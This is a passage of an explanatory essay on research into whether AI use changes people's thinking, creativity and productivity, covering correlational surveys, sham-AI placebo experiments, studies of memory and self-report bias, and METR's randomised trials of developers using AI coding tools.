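|---|---|---|
| AI use weakens thinking | AI use → weaker thinking | People given AI end up thinking worse |
| Weaker thinkers use AI more | Weaker thinking → AI use | No difference |
| A third factor, such as less education, drives both | AI use ← less education → weaker thinking | No difference |

All three could be partly true. People who struggle to weigh up sources have more reason to ask a machine. Education is a plausible third factor, because Gerlich's more educated participants used AI less (a correlation of −0.34) and scored higher on critical thinking (0.34). If education were the only link between AI use and critical thinking, the correlation between them would be about −0.34 × 0.34 = −0.12, much weaker than the observed −0.49, so education alone can't explain the result. Age might explain some of the rest,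 since younger participants used AI more and scored lower, but Gerlich's main regression, which is meant to allow for such differences, doesn't include age.

Mediation analysis doesn't establish the direction of causation either, because the researcher chooses the direction before doing the calculation. The second set of correlations in Gerlich's paper illustrates this: 0.72 between AI use and offloading, −0.75 between offloading and critical thinking, and −0.68 between AI use and critical thinking. If AI use comes first and critical thinking last, 57% of the association runs through offloading. If the order is reversed, so that weak thinkers offload more and therefore use more AI, the figure is almost the same, at 53%.

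The published results also have problems. In September 2025 the journal printed a correction, Gerlich (2025), *Correction*, because a table about "deep thinking activities" was an accidental copy of the one about critical-thinking scores. Gerlich states that his conclusions are unaffected. But in the replacement table, the figures for education and gender still match those in the critical-thinking table, down to the rounding. Two different outcomes would hardly produce identical results, so at least one of the tables is probably still wrong. Gerlich also cites the critical-thinking table as evidence that scores differed between heavier and lighter AI users, but that table has rows only for education, gender, occupation and age.

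Gerlich also interviewed 50 of the participants. One said of using AI more, "It's like I'm losing my ability to think critically." Her claim is about change within one person, whereas the questionnaire compared different people. A correlation between people, whether −0.49 or zero, would not show whether she was right.

### What students said about their creativity

Two surveys of students in China asked directly about change. Fan, Deng and Liu (2025), in *Educational impacts of generative artificial intelligence on learning and performance*, questioned 148 engineering students in late 2024. Fan and Liu (2026), in *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on academic development of Chinese students*, questioned 915 students of the humanities and social sciences in January 2025. Both were partly convenience samples, made up of students who were easy to reach. These are the shares who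 said that AI had improved, hardly changed or reduced their creativity and independent thinking:

| | Improved | Little or no change | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity, engineering | 59% | 30% | 11% |
| Creativity, humanities and social sciences | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| Independent thinking, engineering | 48% | 34% | 18% |
| Independent thinking, humanities and social sciences | 56% | 18% | 26% |

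The engineers answered the question "How significant do you feel generative AI has impacted your creativity?", which could refer to work done with or without AI. Some of the other answers suggest that many respondents were thinking of work done with it. In the humanities and social sciences, 79% said their academic performance had improved, but Fan and Liu suggest that this may partly reflect more polished writing, which markers reward, rather than deeper understanding. Among the engineers, 89% said they learned more efficiently, but only 49% said their academic performance had improved. A university could check that last figure against students' grades, but there are no comparable records of their creativity.

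The students who reported a decline may be no more accurate than the rest. A student who now asks ChatGPT for ideas before trying to think of any will notice that she has fewer ideas of her own. She may conclude that she has become less creative, but she could have fewer ideas only because she has stopped trying to think of them.

Subtracting the 20% from the 61% doesn't show whether AI raised creativity on balance, because the percentages count people without measuring how much each person changed. If 61 students improved slightly and 20 got much worse, the average student could be less creative than before.

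Fan and Liu found that students who said they had used generative AI for more than three years were the most likely to report gains in creativity and independent thinking. They suggest that deeper benefits may take time to develop, but warn that they compared different groups of students rather than following the same students over time. The pattern could also arise if students who found AI unhelpful gave it up early. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, about two years before the survey, so these students were either unusually early users of other systems or mistaken about when they had started.

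### How much people say they use AI

Mistakes like that matter because researchers studying how AI affects people need to know how much those people use it. In his master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, Voncken (2025) compared 24 people's survey answers with 24 donated ChatGPT histories. To protect privacy, he did not match anyone's answers to a history, so he could compare the two groups but couldn't tell how wrong any individual was.

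The groups roughly agreed on the amount of use. The answers implied about two and a half more sessions a week than the histories did, with sessions of similar length. The groups differed much more on the kind of use. The share of people whose typical prompt was a short paragraph was 54 percentage points higher in the answers than in the histories, while the share whose typical prompt was a single line was 42 points lower. The histories also covered a median of four types of task, compared with two in the answers, which were especially likely to omit coding and translation.

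These figures are rough, with only 24 people on each side, but the pattern makes sense. People remember explaining a problem at length and forget the times they typed "shorter" or pasted in a word to translate. Voncken notes that earlier research on other technologies also found that people easily overlook short, interactive use. If so, users will tend to describe their AI use as more thoughtful than it is, which might partly explain the difference between the collaborative work that professionals described to Anthropic and what its logs contained.

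Errors in reported use can weaken or strengthen its correlation with reasoning. Random errors weaken it. Suppose logged use has a correlation of −0.4 with reasoning and 0.5 with reported use. If the errors are random, the correlation between reported use and reasoning will be only −0.4 × 0.5 = −0.2. But people who already worry about their thinking may pay more attention to how often they turn to AI, and so report more use than others with identical logs. A survey that also asked them to rate their own thinking would then find a link between AI use and poor thinking even if logged use and thinking were unrelated.

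### Adding a test

*Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Bari, Islam and colleagues, 2026) combined questions about AI use with seven short reasoning problems. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and participants had to work out the price of the ball. The right answer is 5 cents, but many people say 10. Participants got 68% of the problems right on average. Those who agreed more strongly that AI had reduced their patience with hard problems tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.36.

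This is better evidence than a self-rating, because the problems have right answers. But Bari and colleagues tested only 22 people, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.68 to +0.07. The bat-and-ball puzzle is also so famous that some participants may have known the answer. The study is more useful for showing why a test helps. Participants generally said they had become more confident since they began using AI regularly, but the questionnaire alone would not have shown whether they could solve the problems.

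In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2026) developed a 13-question questionnaire over six studies with 1,341 participants. It covers whether people verify AI output, want to understand how AI works, and reflect on the consequences of relying on it. In the last study, participants also did a fact-checking task with a chatbot built on a GPT model. Those who scored higher on the questionnaire checked more often and in more ways, and judged more accurately which information was true. So people's accounts of how carefully they use AI partly predict what they will do.

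Lau and colleagues also found that people who used AI more often scored higher on their scale, whereas Gerlich found that heavier users scored lower on his. Both results could be correct, because someone who has seen a chatbot make many mistakes may be good at checking its claims but poor at constructing an argument without it. The same three explanations apply to the positive correlation that Lau and colleagues found: using AI may teach people to check it, careful people may find AI more useful, or a third factor, such as an interest in technology, may encourage both using AI and checking it.

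A similar test would make Lee and colleagues' survey much more informative. Researchers could give people AI-written documents with planted errors, some in places where AI is usually reliable and some where it isn't, and count how many each person finds. The office worker who checks the precedents would score higher than the colleague who checks the spelling, even though they gave the same questionnaire answers. Lee and colleagues suggest using tasks, or having people think aloud as they work, to distinguish lower effort from poorer critical thinking.

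A single test still can't show whether AI has changed anyone. Two people who each solve four of Bari's seven problems get the same score, even if one would have solved six before she started using AI and the other only three. Researchers would need a score from before each person started using AI, and a control group. About two thirds of Bari's participants had already used AI regularly for at least a year when he and his colleagues first tested them.

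## Self-help tapes, brainstorming groups and sham AI

Someone who took no test before she began using AI has to rely on her memory of how well she used to think to judge whether it has helped. Decades before chatbots, psychologists found that people's memories of their past abilities shift to fit how they believe they have changed since. They also found that people can sincerely report benefits from products that had no measurable effect.

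### Remembering a worse starting point

In 1984 Michael Conway and Michael Ross published *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had*, an experiment with university students who had signed up for a short course in study skills. The students rated their own skills, and Conway and Ross then randomly assigned them to the course or a waiting list. Afterwards, everyone tried to recall their original ratings. Students who had taken the course remembered rating themselves lower than they had, while students on the waiting list made no consistent error in either direction. The course group also reported more improvement and expected better grades, but their grades were no better than the other group's. Months later, the course group remembered their grades for that term as higher than they were.

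When the copywriter looks back, then, she compares her present self with a remembered self, which may be wrong:

$$\underbrace{\text{now} - \text{remembered before}}_{\text{what she notices}} = \underbrace{(\text{now} - \text{before})}_{\text{real change}} + \underbrace{(\text{before} - \text{remembered before})}_{\text{error of memory}}$$

A user might rate her creativity 6 out of 10 today and would have given it the same rating three years ago. If she now remembers it as a 4, she will perceive a 2-point gain that never happened. A control group doesn't remove this error. Conway and Ross had one, and the people who took the course still reported more improvement than the control group, because only those who took the course had a reason to revise their memories.

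Some researchers prefer ratings made in hindsight. George Howard and colleagues argued in 1979 that people often overrate a skill until training shows them what it involves, so the lower rating they later give their old ability may be more accurate. That could explain why a student would now judge her old note-taking more harshly. But Conway and Ross asked students to recall the ratings they had given, and those answers can be checked against the original ratings.

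The most likely explanation is that people can't look up how they used to be, so they start from how they are now and work backwards, using their beliefs about what has changed. Students who have just finished a course assume that it helped. People with no such belief may instead underestimate how much they change. Kornell and Bjork (2009), in *A Stability Bias in Human Memory*, told participants in 12 experiments that they could study a list of word pairs between one and four times before a test. Participants predicted that they would learn little or nothing from the extra rounds, but they learned a great deal.

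Those were predictions rather than memories, but they are a reason not to assume that people always exaggerate change. A chatbot user who believes that AI makes people creative may remember being less creative than they were, while one who has read that it harms thinking may overestimate how sharp they used to be. Gerlich's interviewee who felt she was losing her ability to think critically could have overestimated her past ability in this way.

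### Tapes with the wrong labels

By one estimate, Americans spent $50 million on subliminal self-help tapes in 1987. Buyers heard music or ocean waves, and the makers claimed to have hidden suggestions beneath the sound, such as "My ability to remember and recall is increasing daily". Many customers wrote to say that the tapes had changed their lives.

Greenwald and colleagues (1991), in *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes*, gave subliminal tapes to 237 people who wanted a better memory or higher self-esteem. They switched some of the labels, so that some people who thought they had a memory tape were listening to a self-esteem tape, and the reverse. They ran the experiment three times, and National Academies Press' *Subliminal Self-Help*, a review of the evidence on these products, describes one of the runs. Researchers recruited people through newspaper advertisements,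 tested their memory and self-esteem, and sent them home to listen every day for five weeks. Half had a correctly labelled tape, and a quarter had each kind of mislabelled tape.

The tests showed no effect from the tapes' content. But whatever the tape actually contained, about half of the people whose tape was labeled "memory" said their memory had improved, and about half of those whose tape was labeled "self-esteem" said their self-esteem had. Across all three runs, more than a third believed they had improved in the specific way the label promised.

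Everyone's scores also rose on both measures, which Greenwald and colleagues call a nonspecific placebo effect. Because everybody had a tape, the researchers couldn't separate the effect of believing in it from that of taking the tests a second time. People may also have volunteered when they felt unusually forgetful or low, and would have felt better a month later anyway. So a listener who said "my memory is better" could have been right even if the tape didn't cause the improvement.

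According to National Academies Press, expectation is perhaps the most important reason why self-help tapes seem to work. In 1958 the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation told viewers of a popular show that it would test subliminal persuasion, without revealing the message, and then flashed "Phone Now" on the screen 352 times. Telephone use didn't rise, but almost half of the nearly 500 viewers who wrote in said they had felt compelled to do something. Many had felt an urge to eat or drink, probably because the programme had mentioned a supposed experiment on selling popcorn and Coke. Effort matters too, because people who have spent money and weeks on a product don't like to conclude that they wasted both, so they look for some change that would justify it.

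When the psychologist Philip Merikle asked people to tell a commercial tape with hidden messages from an identical one without them, they couldn't, so these tapes probably had nothing in them that could help. A chatbot does produce something, so the self-help tape experiment doesn't show that AI users are mistaken, but it does show how many hopeful people may report a benefit when there is none. About 60% of the Chinese students in the surveys by Fan and his colleagues said that AI had improved their creativity. Nobody knows what that figure would have been with a chatbot that had no effect on creativity, but it might have been well above zero.

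### The illusion of group productivity

Brainstorming is a closer parallel to using a chatbot, because the other people in the group contribute real ideas. Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised it in the 1950s, claimed that the average person thinks of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. In 1958 Donald Taylor, Paul Berry and Clifford Block compared groups of four with sets of four people who worked separately. They combined the lists from each set, counting duplicates once. The sets produced nearly twice as many ideas as the groups, and later experiments have repeatedly found the same pattern.

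Paul Paulus and colleagues reported in 1993 that most people expected to think of more ideas in a group than alone. People who had just brainstormed in a group also rated their own performance more favourably than people who had worked alone, although they had produced fewer ideas. Paulus and colleagues called this the illusion of group productivity.

Other researchers have suggested two causes, and both could affect chatbot users. Wolfgang Stroebe and colleagues proposed in 1992 that group members have trouble telling their own ideas from other people's, and so take credit for some that they only heard. Bernard Nijstad and colleagues proposed in 2006 that people in groups less often try and fail to think of an idea, because somebody else is usually talking, and that having fewer failures makes them feel they performed better. A copywriter who can get twenty slogans from a chatbot in ten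 seconds rarely gets stuck, and a week later she may not remember which slogans were hers.

People working with a chatbot may not lose ideas the way brainstorming groups do. One of the main causes in groups is that only one person can speak at a time, so the others forget or drop their ideas while they wait, and a chatbot doesn't make anyone wait for a turn. But the copywriter could still overestimate her share of the ideas, even if she and the chatbot do produce more together. Researchers could check this by asking users, a week after a session, which ideas were theirs and which were the chatbot's, and comparing the answers with the log.

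### Reporting the causes of one's own thoughts

The copywriter also claims that ChatGPT caused her to become more creative. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the causes of their own judgments. They argued that people explaining their own behaviour usually pick a cause that seems plausible, much as an onlooker would.

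In one of their demonstrations, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. No one gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it. In another demonstration, students memorised pairs of words and then named a detergent. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide, but they tended to give other reasons for their choice, such as that Tide was the best-known brand.

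Critics have narrowed the conclusion considerably. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson knew what influenced people only because they had compared groups, which participants couldn't do because each had been in just one group. Ben Newell and David Shanks suggested in 2014 that the shoppers may have worked from left to right, switching to each new pair unless it seemed worse than the one before. If so, they were correct to deny preferring things on the right. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report their thoughts fairly accurately if they say them aloud while working, but less accurately if a researcher asks them afterwards to explain why.

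People can often say what went through their minds, but not what they would have thought otherwise. The copywriter may correctly report that the chatbot mentioned a lighthouse and that her slogan grew out of it, and the log could confirm this, but she still doesn't know what she would have written without the chatbot.

### Telling people that an AI is helping them

Several researchers have run versions of the tape experiment with sham AI. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) asked people online to unscramble letters into words, such as PERSON, with 45 seconds per word. In the first experiment they recruited 369 people and analysed results from 255. Most of those left out had misunderstood the instructions. The researchers told one group that the difficulty would not be adjusted, a second that the system would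 choose easier puzzles after mistakes and harder ones after successes, and a third that an AI would read their stress levels through the webcam and adjust the puzzles accordingly. In fact, everyone got the same 20 words in random order.

People who thought the system was responding to their errors expected to do better than those who expected no help, and afterwards still thought they had done better. The webcam story had no clear effect on either rating. The three groups solved similar shares of the puzzles: 71% in the group expecting no help, 71% with the supposed error-based system and 68% with the supposed webcam AI.

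In the second experiment, 75 of the 100 people recruited each tried 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it, in random order. This time people expected the AI to help. On average, they predicted they would solve 24.4 puzzles with it and 21.1 without it, but they actually solved about 24.5 and 24.3. Their average prediction for the sham AI was almost exactly right, but they underestimated how well they would do alone. They rated their performance lower after trying the puzzles, but the ratings fell about equally for both conditions, so people still believed they had done better with the AI.

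Those people may have been reasonable judges of how well they did overall. In the first experiment, people who rated their performance higher afterwards had generally solved more puzzles, with a correlation of .40. But people misjudged the difference the AI had made, which is what the copywriter has to judge.

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, tried to make some participants expect an AI to worsen their performance. In their laboratory, a letter flashed for a twentieth of a second and participants pressed a key to say which of two similar letters, such as E and F, it had been. The researchers attached electrodes to participants' fingers and said that an AI would use the readings to adjust the pace of the task. They told about half of the 64 participants that the system had improved performance and reduced stress in the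 past, and told the rest that it was unreliable and had worsened performance and raised stress. Each person did 200 trials with the AI supposedly on and 200 with it off.

The bad reviews made little difference. Both groups expected to get more letters right with the AI on, and afterwards believed they had. Their estimates from before and after averaged 142 correct answers out of 200 with the AI and 130 without. People did perform slightly better with the AI on, answering in 604 milliseconds instead of 611 and getting 90.1% right instead of 89.4%. So they credited the AI with about 13 extra correct answers, when the measured difference was between one and two.

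Even that small gain may be chance. The difference in speed varied greatly between people, and its average was only 0.12 of the standard deviation of those individual differences. Even if the sham AI had no effect, a gap at least that large would appear in about a third of experiments with 58 people, the number whose answers Kloft and colleagues analysed. The researchers' own analysis gave a much more confident result because it allowed people to differ in overall speed but assumed that the sham AI changed everyone's speed by the same amount. This made thousands of key presses count almost as separate pieces of evidence. The evidence for inflated expectations is stronger. In an online follow-up with 90 people, who all read the negative description, most measures of expectation were still favourable to the AI. Requiring people to prove they had understood the description reduced their optimism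 but didn't reverse it.

In the most recent experiment, by von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, 28 students used an ordinary computer mouse to click on targets. In one round the researchers called it a normal mouse. In another they said that a predictive AI was correcting the cursor's path, and in a third that an AI was using readings from a sensor on the student's other hand. Small, distant targets take longer to hit, so they measured throughput, which combines the difficulty of each movement with the time it takes:

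$$\text{throughput} = \frac{\log_2(2 \times \text{distance} / \text{width})}{\text{time}}$$

For example, a target 2 cm wide and 16 cm away has a difficulty of log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and someone who hits it in 0.8 seconds has a throughput of 5 bits per second. (The researchers replaced the target's actual width with one based on how widely the clicks scattered, so that careless speed earned no credit.)

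On a seven-point scale, students rated their expected performance at 3.6 with the ordinary mouse and about 5.6 with either supposed AI. Their throughput was 5.54 bits per second with the ordinary mouse, 5.57 with the predictive AI and 5.60 with the sensor, differences of about 1% that could easily be chance. Their ratings of workload and ease of use did not differ reliably either.

In interviews afterwards, though, most of the same students said they had noticed the AI helping. They described the predictive mouse as "smoother" and "faster", and one liked being able to make smaller hand movements. Only a few wondered whether they had just had more practice. Asking people about an AI's help in an interview may therefore draw out reports of help that they wouldn't express on a rating scale, which is another reason to be cautious about what users told Claude.

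### Why the findings conflict

The three papers seem to disagree about whether belief in an AI changes only expectations, also people's later judgments, or even their performance. Most of the disagreement disappears when the results are side by side:

| Study | Expected beforehand | Judged afterwards | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, second experiment | Better with AI | Better with AI; workload no different | 61.2% correct with AI, 60.8% without |
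| Kloft and colleagues | Better with AI | More correct answers with AI; workload no different | 90.1% correct with AI, 89.4% without |
| von Felten and colleagues | Better with AI | Workload and ease of use no different | 5.57 and 5.60 bits per second with AI, 5.54 without |

In all three, people expected the AI to help, but it didn't change how hard they said the task had been. Kosch and Kloft found that people still believed afterwards that the AI had helped, but they had asked people directly to compare their performance with and without it. Von Felten and colleagues asked for that comparison only beforehand. In their later questionnaires, people rated each round separately, so the answers couldn't have revealed that belief.

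The findings on measured performance conflict mostly because of limited precision. With 28 people, von Felten and colleagues could expect to detect a medium-sized effect, but would probably have missed one as small as Kloft and colleagues reported. Together, the results are consistent with a very small effect on performance, or none, and a much larger effect on what people believe about their performance.

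The tasks may explain some of the rest. People can feel whether a familiar computer mouse is responding as usual, but they have no experience of an AI that chooses puzzles by reading their faces. It is also hard to get much better at spotting a letter or clicking a target by believing that you can. Creative work may be different, because someone who thinks she has a brilliant assistant might keep going for another half an hour or dare to write down a stranger idea. None of these experiments involved writing, creative ideas or a chatbot, and none lasted more than about 70 minutes, so they can't show how large the expectation effect would be after months of using ChatGPT.

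### What to do when people know they are using AI

Drug researchers deal with expectations by blinding, which means keeping patients from knowing whether they are getting, say, a painkiller or a sugar pill that looks the same. The sham AIs above could deceive people because they supposedly worked in the background, but anyone given a sham ChatGPT would see at once that it wasn't answering them. In a trial that compares ChatGPT with no ChatGPT, everybody knows their group. People who get it may try harder, and people who don't may feel cheated and try less, which could explain part of any difference between the groups.

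Researchers can reduce the problem in several ways, none of which solves it completely.

An **active control** group gets something else that people believe in, such as a search engine and a well-regarded book on creative techniques. Walter Boot and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that this works only if both groups expect the same amount of improvement on the same tests, and that psychologists had rarely checked whether they did. A group given a book is a poor comparison if it expects less improvement than the group given ChatGPT.

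**Measured expectations.** Kosch and colleagues recommend asking people how much they expect to gain before they start, then allowing for their answers in the analysis. Every trial could do this with little effort. But optimism isn't randomly assigned. In the second puzzle experiment, people who expected more from the AI did somewhat better with it than without it (a correlation of .28), and the researchers treat this as a sign that belief helps. It could also mean that some people had good reasons for their predictions, such as having tired by the end of the first round.

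**Undisclosed model versions.** Everyone uses a chatbot, but nobody knows whether theirs runs on a strong model or a weak one. Researchers can go further and vary what they tell people independently of what they give them, as Greenwald and colleagues did with the tapes. Suppose they do this with four equal groups, who then take a test of ideas without AI and get these invented average scores:

| | Told it is the new model | Told it is the old model |
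|---|---|---|
| Has the new model | 56 | 52 |
| Has the old model | 54 | 50 |

Comparing people who have the new model and know it with people who have the old model and know it gives a difference of 56 − 50 = 6 points. The table shows that 4 of those points come from what people were told and only 2 from the model. This design measures only the benefit of a better chatbot over a worse one, and both might help or harm people compared with no chatbot. It also requires lying to half of the participants, so the researchers would have to tell them the truth afterwards. They could avoid the lie by telling everyone only that they will get one of two versions, but then they couldn't measure the effect of the label.

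Experts who judge stories or designs shouldn't know which ones people produced with AI, because knowing may lead them to score those higher or lower. They may still recognise a chatbot's style, so researchers should also ask them to guess which ones involved AI, and should report how often they guess right. This is less of a problem in a withdrawal test, where people work without the chatbot, although some may have picked up its habits.

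Tests with right answers also offer some protection against expectation effects, since performance barely changed in the sham-AI experiments even when beliefs changed a lot. Kosch and colleagues warn against relying on this too heavily, because they found a link between expectation and performance. The risk is greater over several months, because people who expect to improve may practise more.

### A blinded test that users can run themselves

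A trial can be blinded cheaply if the participants do it themselves. Some people microdose, which means taking very small doses of psychedelic drugs, and many say it makes them more creative or focused. In 2021 Balázs Szigeti and colleagues published a trial in which people who were already planning to microdose blinded themselves. Following instructions, they hid their own drugs in opaque capsules, left identical capsules empty, and sorted the capsules into envelopes marked with codes. They then mixed up the envelopes, so that only the researchers' computer could identify which ones they were using. For four weeks they took the capsules and completed questionnaires and tests online.

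The trial had 191 participants, far more than most laboratory studies of psychedelics. People who took microdoses reported better well-being after four weeks than before, but people who took empty capsules improved by a similar amount. Without that comparison, the results would have seemed to confirm what microdosers say. There were some small differences on days when people took the drug, which Szigeti and colleagues attributed to participants who had correctly guessed what was in the capsule.

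Chatbot users could run a similar trial with two models. A simple program would randomly assign each volunteer a strong model or a much weaker one for a month, and both would appear in the same plain window without a name. The volunteers would rate their creativity each week and take a short test without AI at the beginning and end of the month. If both groups reported the same improvement, the model's quality probably had little effect on their reports. As in the microdosing trial, the volunteers would be enthusiasts, so the result might not hold for people who had to use AI at work.

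The test would also fail if people could easily tell which model they had, so each volunteer should guess at the end. With 100 volunteers, about 50 would be right by luck, and rarely more than 60. A higher number would mean that many had worked out which model they had, which is quite likely if one model makes obvious mistakes. Researchers could make guessing harder by choosing two models closer in quality, but they would then need more volunteers to detect any difference between them.

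## Software developers who misjudged their own speed

The sham AIs in the puzzle and mouse experiments did nothing, so people who credited them with large benefits were wrong. A real AI tool may help, so an enthusiastic report about one could be correct. To check, researchers need to ask people how much the AI helped them and measure how much it helped those same people, in the same units. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, did both with a group of software developers in early 2025.

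### A coin flip for every task

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

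Each developer listed real tasks the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and broke up any that would take more than about two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and noted how long each task took, including any changes a reviewer asked for. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden.

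METR randomised tasks rather than people, so every developer worked both with and without AI. This matters a great deal with so few participants. If METR had given AI to eight developers and withheld it from the other eight, one or two unusually fast people could have decided the result. However, randomising tasks can't detect lasting changes in ability. If using Cursor on Monday made someone a better or worse programmer, the change would affect Tuesday's task whether or not AI was allowed on it.

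By chance, the tasks with AI allowed were slightly bigger jobs. Developers had forecast that they would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 for the others. Becker and colleagues allowed for this with a regression:

$$\log(\text{time taken}) = \alpha + \beta \cdot \text{AI} + \delta \cdot \log(\text{forecast without AI}) + \text{error}$$

Here AI is 1 if developers were allowed to use AI on the task, as decided by the coin flip, and 0 if not. Because the equation uses logarithms, the proportional change in time is $e^{\beta} - 1$. A β of 0.174 gives 0.19, so tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2% longer to 39% longer. Dividing the average time for tasks where AI was allowed by the average for tasks where it wasn't would have given a 34% increase.

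The study compares tasks where AI was allowed with tasks where it wasn't, even though developers used no AI on about 16% of the recorded tasks where it was allowed. Comparing by assignment rather than by actual use is called intention-to-treat analysis. If the researchers had counted only the tasks on which developers chose to use AI, those choices would have determined which tasks were compared, defeating the purpose of random assignment.

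### What the developers believed

Suppose a task would take 100 minutes without AI. Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut this to 76 minutes, on average. In a survey at the end of the trial, they estimated that AI had cut the time to 80 minutes, but the measured time with AI was 119 minutes.

The evidence that the developers misjudged AI's effect is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, the favourable end of the range, their estimate of a 20% time saving was 22 percentage points too high. The range widens somewhat if the analysis also allows for chance variation in which developers took part, but it would have to widen a long way to include a 20% saving. Experts also overestimated the saving. Becker and colleagues gave a detailed description of the trial to 34 economists, who predicted a 39% saving, and 54 machine-learning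 specialists, who predicted 38%.

The developers were good at judging other things about their time. The 19% comes from their own notes of how long each task took, and these notes were reliable. On the tasks where the researchers could compare the notes with screen recordings, the slowdown was 24% according to the notes and 25% according to the length of the recordings. The developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take also had correlations of about .6 with the actual times. They had some idea of where AI would be useful, since it didn't slow them down on the tasks where they had forecast the largest savings.

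The developers misjudged how long their tasks would have taken without AI. Someone who spends 119 minutes on a task and believes that AI saved 20% of the time must think it would have taken 119 / 0.8 ≈ 149 minutes without AI, but the trial's estimate is 100. The developers had notes on other tasks they had done without AI, but each person had done only a few, all of different sizes, so the slowdown would have been hard to spot.

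METR wrote in 2026 that it knew of no other study that had both surveyed people about AI's effect on their productivity and measured that effect on the same people in a field experiment. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes the nearest comparison, a trial of the AI coding assistant GitHub Copilot in which freelancers did an artificial task, a short, standard programming job. Those with Copilot finished 56% faster but estimated their gain at about 35%. That looks like an underestimate, but the confidence interval for the measured gain ran from 21% to 89%, so they may have been about right.

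### Why AI might have slowed them down

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, though they warned that it was only suggestive. One is that the developers knew their code so well that AI had little to add. The projects were also large and complicated, and much of what a contributor needed to know wasn't written down.

Another explanation is that the AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions and, when AI was allowed, spent about 9% of their time checking and tidying its output. One participant said he "wasted at least an hour" trying to solve a problem with AI before he undid all the changes and wrote the code himself. Another, who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points when a programmer saves or shares code) for the first time, said the job would have taken three more hours without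 AI. Both could be right about their own tasks, because AI can slow developers down on average and still save them a lot of time on some tasks, especially unfamiliar ones.

The remaining explanation is that the developers' over-optimism may itself have helped cause the slowdown. They didn't have to use AI, but they believed it was saving them time, so they had no reason to stop.

They may also have been trading speed for ease. One developer said working with AI "felt like less effort", although another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor. If people judge speed partly by how hard they worked, easier work will seem faster. This explanation would fit the survey by Lee and colleagues, in which most people reported less mental effort with AI, but METR's trial didn't test it.

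The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. The only developer who initially reported more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was about 25% faster with AI. After the paper appeared, a second participant told the researchers that they had misreported their experience and had really had more than 100 hours. This person had been slower with AI, and including their tasks reduced the 25% speedup to about zero. Skill with the tools could still matter, but two people are too few to settle the question.

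The developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, with tools that companies have since replaced. The 19% slowdown applies to experts using those tools on code they knew well. Becker and colleagues said at the time that better models might soon speed up the same developers on the same projects.

### Speed and good thinking

The trial measured only how AI affected developers' speed while they were using it. Reviewers held the finished code to a high standard whether or not developers had used AI, and the researchers saw no obvious difference in quality. The researchers didn't measure whether the solutions were more original, whether the developers reasoned better, or what the developers could do afterwards without AI.

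Researchers can't assume that the developers' 39-point error applies to every claim about AI, so they have to measure the error separately for each ability, as they have done for reasoning with logic problems. People may judge creativity even less accurately than time, since the copywriter has nothing like a clock to correct her. But speed could be unusually easy to misjudge, because code that appears in seconds makes the whole job feel fast even if fixing it takes an hour, and someone who is wrong about time may still recognise a better slogan.

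### When developers would not work without AI

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they don't trust its results. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. The coin flip worked as before, but the pay was $50 an hour instead of $150.

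| | Estimated change in time with AI allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means that tasks took less time. Taken at face value, the results mean that AI first slowed the returning developers down and later sped them up, although both of the newer ranges include the possibility of no effect.

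Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which was a problem for the study. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One developer admitted to avoiding jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The lower pay probably made the problem worse.

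An invented example shows how this affects the estimate. A developer has ten tasks that would each take her an hour without AI. AI saves her three minutes on each of eight tasks. The other two suit AI very well, and it cuts them to 24 minutes each.

| | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight ordinary tasks | 480 | 456 | 5% |
| Two tasks that suit AI | 120 | 48 | 60% |
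| All ten tasks | 600 | 504 | 16% |

If she submits only the eight ordinary tasks because she doesn't want to do the other two by hand, the trial will estimate a time saving of about 5%, when AI saves 16% across all her work. The coin flip allows a fair comparison on the tasks she submits, but the researchers learn nothing from it about the ones she keeps back.

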